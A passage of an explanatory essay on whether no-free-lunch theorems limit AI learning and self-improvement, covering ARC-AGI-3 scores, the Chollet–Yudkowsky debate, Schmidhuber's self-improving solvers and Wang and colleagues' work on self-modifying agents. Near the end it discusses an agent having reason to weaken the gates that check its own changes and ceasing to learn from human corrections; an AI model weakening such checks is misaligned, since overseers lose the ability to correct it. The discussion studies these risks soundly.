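The best models scored 0.5% or less in March. Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend on the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's minimal setup, now called Standard, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. A newer setup, called Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the July figure for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

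| Date (2026) | Model | Minimal setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required the adapter. The November figure for the minimal setup comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, which also gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in that setup.

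Part of the early failure came from a setup that made the models forget. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet it could hardly play these games. OpenAI found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model could no longer use that experience. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But the models themselves also improved greatly, since the best score in the minimal setup rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

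They also learn from few attempts. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded, but reports that the best ones no longer do.

Much smaller systems can do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs offline on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a related competition. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files and consults them as it plays, without adjusting its network to the games it is tested on. According to Faisal, the winning entry in that competition scored 72.56%. These purpose-built systems scored lower than the best general-purpose models, but the comparison is not a fair test of specialisation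 because the competition set strict hardware limits.

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on games that it had to learn while playing them. The results are evidence against the idea that a system needs a separate specialisation for each task, but they provide little evidence about performance on very different tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is an AGI.

### What the games have in common

Unfamiliar games can still share much structure. The games in ARC-AGI-3 avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, but deliberately rely on what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the expectations that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. A player who expects these regularities has a large advantage over one who considers every possible rule equally likely.

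The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical relative of mutual algorithmic information, but taken literally it is very lenient. Suppose the shortest solution to each game has 1,000 lines. A program that solves both must have at least 1,000 lines, half the combined total, so the pair fails only if a program of exactly that length solves both. Real solutions are seldom as short as possible, so more pairs may fail in practice, but two games can still share most of their structure and pass.

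Within a game, the regularities last long enough for the player to learn and use them. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The rules are deterministic, so an action that works in a given situation will work there again. Mistakes are usually recoverable, because some games have an undo action and human testers could restart a level. Learning would be harder if the first wrong move could be fatal.

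The selection of games also matters. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so luck is rarely enough. They also required that at least two people out of ten could finish each game, which means that every game suits human biases to some extent. If they had drawn the result of every action at random, and no situation ever repeated, Hibbard's theorem would apply, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a person and somebody pressing keys at random would earn the same reward on average.

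## Do the theorems limit self-improvement?

An AI system that can design AI systems might design a better version of itself, which might then design an even better one. If each step made the next one easier, the result could be an *intelligence explosion*. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that no such explosion can happen, partly on the basis of the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

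Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that this follows from the theorem that no algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems. He argued that intelligence must therefore be specialised for particular problems, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily more intelligent, because its body and surroundings would have to develop too.

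Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published the reply. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but pointed out that it averages over all sequences of events as if they were equally likely, which they aren't in our universe. Here, some learners are more general than others, and the more general ones need not do much worse at any task.

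The reply compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular bent coin. Another uses Laplace's rule, which starts at 50% and moves towards the frequency seen so far. The table shows how many bits each forecaster loses over 1,000 tosses.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Always says 50% | Always says 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
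| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |

Laplace's rule scores 5 bits worse than a constant 50% forecast when there is nothing to learn, and hundreds of bits better when there is. If all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records are equally likely, nobody can expect to beat the constant forecast. But anyone who thinks bent coins are at all common should prefer Laplace's rule.

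Chollet's argument that the theorem makes general intelligence impossible therefore fails, because it needs all problems to count equally. The same argument would imply that people are no more capable than chimpanzees, since the two do equally well averaged over all possible problems, yet people have walked on the Moon. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and wrote that using it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms in the rest of the essay.

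Yudkowsky's step doesn't show that an explosion would happen either. Regularities leave room for better learners, but that room can run out, as the first row of the table shows. If the coin's bend is all there is to learn, no redesign of Laplace's rule can be expected to save more than a few bits. How much today's systems could be improved depends on the problems they face. MIRI's reply claims only to test Chollet's arguments against an explosion, not to make the whole case for one. Some of those arguments, such as the claim that other parts of a system become bottlenecks when one part improves, don't use the theorem and need their own evidence.

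The reply also distinguishes needing some experience from needing a lot. An AI that had to control an octopus's body would have to practise, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it would need three days or thirty years.

### Keeping only the changes that pay

Schmidhuber's self-improving system, from the same report as the argument about incompressible test sets, writes its own programs by drawing instructions at random, with a separate set of probabilities for each position in the program. At first all instructions are equally likely. Some instructions change these probabilities, including the probabilities of making further changes, so the system can in principle learn any learning method that fits in its memory.

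Most random changes are harmful, so the system needs a way to undo them. Before each change, it saves the old probabilities. Afterwards, it keeps comparing the reward per unit of time since that change with the reward per unit of time since the previous surviving change (or since the system started, if there is none). If the newer figure isn't higher, it restores the old probabilities. The measured time includes time spent on learning, so that time counts against a change that required it.

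Suppose the system makes change A at time 1,000 and change B at time 2,000.

| Time | Total reward | Rate since the start | Rate since A | Rate since B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |
| 3,000 | 600 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 700 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At time 3,000, both changes look good. Then rewards fall, and at time 4,000 the rate since B no longer exceeds the rate since A, so the system undoes B. It keeps A, because the rate since A is still above the rate since the start.

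Schmidhuber proves that whenever the system has finished this check, rewards have come in faster since each surviving change than since any earlier one. He adds that this holds in any environment, which is true only because the result describes the past. He acknowledges that when the system keeps A for the future, it assumes that what has seemed useful until now will remain useful, although this may have been a fluke.

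A change that looks useful may stop helping later, or may never have helped at all. If the system's rewards come from picking fruit, they may have risen after change B because summer arrived. Schmidhuber remarks in a footnote that there is no proof that you won't be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago. If all sequences of future rewards were equally likely whatever the system did, keeping the changes that had *lowered* its rewards would work as well on average as keeping those that had raised them.

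The rule also adapts slowly after a long success. Change B had 1,000 good steps, and removing it took 1,000 bad ones. After 10,000 good steps, it would have taken 10,000 bad ones. When rewards fall, the system cannot distinguish a change in the environment from a delayed effect of its own earlier actions. Restoring the old probabilities also doesn't undo what those actions did to the world, so the rule doesn't protect against traps.

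Schmidhuber grants that a system with so many options may start at a disadvantage. On a toy problem, a programmer can usually give a simpler learner enough built-in knowledge to win easily. The self-improving system can catch up only if the environment has regularities that last long enough for it to find and then benefit from them.

### Sixty tasks in a row

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a later system that shows how large the gain can be. The system starts from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which tries all programs but divides the available time among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. If no program solves the problem, the method doubles the time and starts again. If a solution has a prior probability of one in a thousand and runs for a thousand steps, the method finds it within about two million steps.

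Levin's method carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Schmidhuber's solver stores each successful program. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest one and the other half on fresh programs, which can copy and edit any stored code. A program's first instructions can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, so the solver can search for better search methods.

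Schmidhuber gave it sixty tasks in order. The first thirty were to write a string of *k* 1s followed by *k* 2s, for each *k* from 1 to 30. The other thirty were Towers of Hanoi puzzles with 1 to 30 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,073,741,823 moves.

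The solver took about a third of a day on an ordinary personal computer to find a program for all the strings, and a few more days to find one for all the towers. The two kinds of task look unrelated, but they have the same structure:

- To write the string for *k*, write a 1, then the string for *k* − 1, then a 2.
- To move *k* disks, move the top *k* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the *k* − 1 on top of it.

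Each solution uses a smaller version of itself. The solver reused code from the string tasks to shift its search probabilities, which made its search for the tower program about 1,000 times faster.

This speed-up depended on the two sets of tasks having something in common, and Schmidhuber chose the strings to teach the solver about recursion. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making some programs a thousand times more likely makes others less likely, and a puzzle whose solution was among those others would have taken longer. But the solver limits this loss by reserving time for fresh programs, and Schmidhuber puts the slowdown at a small factor, such as 8. The method is therefore worth using for anyone who thinks that related tasks are fairly common.

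The solver learned nothing about the world from the string tasks. The rules of the puzzle already determined its solution, and a slower search would have found the same program.

### What no program can create

A system can gain only a strictly limited amount by redesigning itself without new data. Ebtekar and colleagues compare each learner with Solomonoff induction given everything the learner already has. Their result on the creation of information covers any program that writes the code of a new predictor, whether or not it makes random choices. If that program is *r* bits long, the new code is expected to contain at most *r* bits of additional information about the data, and no more than the program itself contained, plus a constant in each case.

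The proof goes roughly like this:

1. "Run the writing program, then use whatever it writes to help predict the data" is itself a program, and it is only slightly longer than *r* bits.
2. Solomonoff induction already includes that program, with a weight of about 2⁻ʳ.
3. Having the new code can therefore multiply the probability of the data by at most about 2ʳ on average, which corresponds to *r* bits.

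Because the bound holds for the average multiplier, the chance of exceeding it by ten bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024.

A long chain of redesigns doesn't get around this limit. If version 1 writes version 2, which writes version 3, and so on, then running version 1 produces all the others. The theorem therefore applies to the whole chain as one program, whose length is that of version 1 plus about ten bits to specify stopping at version 1,000. If version 1 contains no information about tomorrow's coin tosses, version 1,000 can't be expected to predict them either.

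However, the theorem ignores computing time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Imagine a machine that turns a secret 40-bit number into an endless sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows how the machine works and has seen a hundred entries almost certainly has enough information to predict the rest, since only one of the 1.1 trillion possible secret numbers is likely to fit. But a computer that tests a million numbers a second may need almost 13 days to find it, while one that is a thousand times faster needs at most about 18 minutes. If each prediction is due within an hour, the slower computer may do no better than guessing for the first several days, even though it has the same information as the faster one.

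Real learners are much further from this limit than the first computer. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a simple way to approximate their ideal by running all programs side by side. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the rival program the learner has to match. For a rival of only 100 bits, the slowdown could be a factor of about 10³⁰.

Deduction can also give a learner better methods without giving it new information. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computing power, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They say it is an open question how much of that design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is historical accident. Anyone who could think for long enough could have worked out the part that follows from the task, so a system could find further improvements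 of that kind by reasoning about data it already has.

The limit also applies only while the learner's information stays the same. A telescope can reveal facts that nobody could have deduced. A system that can run experiments can learn things version 1 didn't know, and it can get better at choosing which ones to run. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds is responsible for some effect. Testing them one at a time takes up to 1,023 tests, while testing half of the remaining candidates together each time takes ten. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, because a yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit. If each test takes a week, a system that thinks a million times faster still needs ten weeks, unless it finds another kind of test or can run several at once. Chollet had this sort of bottleneck in mind, and it doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

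### Free lunches in self-play

Systems can also improve by playing against themselves. Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any person, in three days and without using human games. Wolpert and Macready had already shown, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), that their theorem for search doesn't carry over to self-play, because some methods of training a champion are better than others even when all possible games count equally.

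A very small game shows this. The champion chooses move A or B, and the opponent, who sees the move, answers with reply 1 or 2. Each of the four combinations is either a win or a loss for the champion, so there are 16 possible games. A good champion wins whichever reply the opponent gives. During training, we can test two of the four combinations before settling on A or B.

| Tests during training | Games in which the champion always wins |
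|---|---|
| None | 4 of 16 |
| A and B, each against reply 1 | 6 of 16 |
| A against both replies | 7 of 16 |

With the last method, A wins both tests in 4 games, so we choose A. In the other 12 games we choose B, which happens to win against both replies in 3 of them. With the middle method, at least one move wins its test in 12 games. We choose a move that won, but the reply we didn't test beats it in half of those games. In the remaining 4 games, both moves lose to reply 1.

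In the original theorem, a search method's score depends only on the values it has found. Here, the score also depends on how the champion would do against untested replies, and two wins for the same move are worth more than one win for each of two moves. Wolpert and Macready's result is therefore an exception to the claim that all search methods are equal on average. But past results don't help predict new ones, because after any two tests, each untested combination is a win in exactly half of the games that remain possible. The better method scores higher because it chooses which combinations to test based on how the champion is scored.

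This exception can't explain much of AlphaGo Zero's success. Go has far too many positions for any program to test a meaningful share of them, so AlphaGo Zero had to judge new positions by their resemblance to old ones. That works because Go is highly regular. The rules also fit on a page and determine the result of every possible line of play, so AlphaGo Zero never lacked information. As with the tower program, its skill followed from what it was already given, and the difficulty was working it out. Self-play is much less powerful where the rules are unknown, because a system that practices in a mistaken model of the world only learns to win in that model.

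### When an agent outgrows its data

Self-improvement can also make a system worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change the family of rules they choose from. Each agent changes itself when it can prove the change will immediately increase its *utility*, a score that may depend on its fit to the data, its speed or anything else it can measure.

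In the main example, an agent has to answer yes or no for each number between −1 and 1. It uses the sign of a polynomial and can raise the degree by one whenever that seems to help. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the training data. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of answers to 20 questions, so an agent with 20 examples can reach a perfect fit even if the answers are coin tosses. By the time the degree reaches 39, the family of rules has a VC dimension of 40, so the textbook theorem applies, and any learner with 20 examples does badly in some environment where a perfect rule exists in the family.

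Wang and colleagues prove a general version. They combine all the families the agent could ever reach into one. The agent is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if this combined family has finite VC dimension. The proof applies the standard results on VC dimension to the combined family.

Keeping each family small isn't enough. Suppose an agent considers only one function from oatmeal bowls to tastes at a time, but can swap it for any other. Each one-function family has a VC dimension of 0, but the 256 functions together have a VC dimension of 8, the highest possible for eight bowls. An agent that keeps swapping until a function fits is in effect choosing from all 256.

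They also show that an agent can lose this guarantee through its own choices, but that result needs stronger assumptions. The agent must always be able to raise its VC dimension without worsening the fit, and its utility must include a bonus for a higher VC dimension. An agent with such a bonus unsurprisingly keeps raising it. The more realistic danger is that nothing stops an agent from raising its VC dimension when each step improves its score on the same limited data.

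Reducing its memory can also make an agent unable to learn. The class of rules "yes if the number is at least *k*", for whole numbers *k*, has a VC dimension of only 1. But an agent that cuts its memory to a thousand possible states can represent at most a thousand of these rules, and it will fail if the true one isn't among them.

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose two checks, which they call gates. A change must improve the agent's results on held-back data by a clear margin, and the new family of rules must lie inside a larger family, fixed in advance, with a limited VC dimension. If the error measured on the held-back data is within ε of the true error for every rule in the larger family, the measured improvement can overstate the true improvement by at most 2ε. A measured improvement of at least 2ε + τ therefore guarantees a true improvement of at least τ. If τ is one percentage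 point, an agent that starts with an error of 30%, in a family whose best rule has an error of 10%, can make at most 20 changes.

The required margin can be large. With a VC dimension of 10, 95% confidence and 10,000 held-back cases, ε is about 3.6 points, ignoring constants. A change then has to improve the measured error by more than 8 points, so the agent will reject many changes that would have helped. With a million held-back cases, the threshold falls to about 1.7 points.

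The gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues admit that an agent may have a reason to do so, and that guarding the gates with another gate leads to a regress, which they do not solve. Schmidhuber's system avoids the problem by making the rule for undoing changes the one part it can't rewrite. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to human corrections. It treats feedback from people as another kind of training data, from which an agent may stop generalising if its self-changes make its family of rules too large.

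An agent with a growing family of rules may still succeed. It loses a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, which is a worst-case standard similar to the one behind the claim that there is no universal learner. Networks that can memorise random labels have no useful guarantee of this kind but still classify real photographs well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorems also assume that the examples and the later cases come from one fixed distribution, but an agent that acts on the world often changes the cases it will meet.

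### What would test the limit?

Wang and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly revise parts of their own learning process. These systems may update their prompts, code, tools or stored memories over repeated trials. If they take over more of the work of building their successors, the pace of AI research might seem to show whether the theorems limit self-improvement.

One difficulty is that a share of the work is not a rate of progress. Suppose AI did a quarter of a lab's research in no time at all, while the other three quarters took as long as before. The lab would then finish the whole only 1.33 times as fast, and a gain of that size would be hard to tell apart from the effect of more computing power or more staff. (AI may also speed up the work that people lead, which this calculation leaves out.)

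The lab's progress, even if measured exactly, would be little evidence for or against the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems concern an average over all environments and the lab works in only one, so rapid self-improvement would not refute them. Steady progress could just as well result from chip shortages or slow experiments, so it wouldn't confirm them.

The lab's progress also wouldn't test the limit on creating information if its systems kept receiving new data from experiments and users. To test that limit, researchers would have to cut a system off from new data, let it redesign itself, and then ask it two kinds of question. The system could keep getting better at questions whose answers follow from its existing data, such as the best move in a game with known rules, but it should stop improving on questions that the data leave open, such as the results of tomorrow's coin tosses,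 however many times it rewrites itself.

A lab that keeps the changes that raise its test scores follows much the same rule as Schmidhuber's system and relies on the same assumption. The changes will help with later work to the extent that that work resembles the tests.
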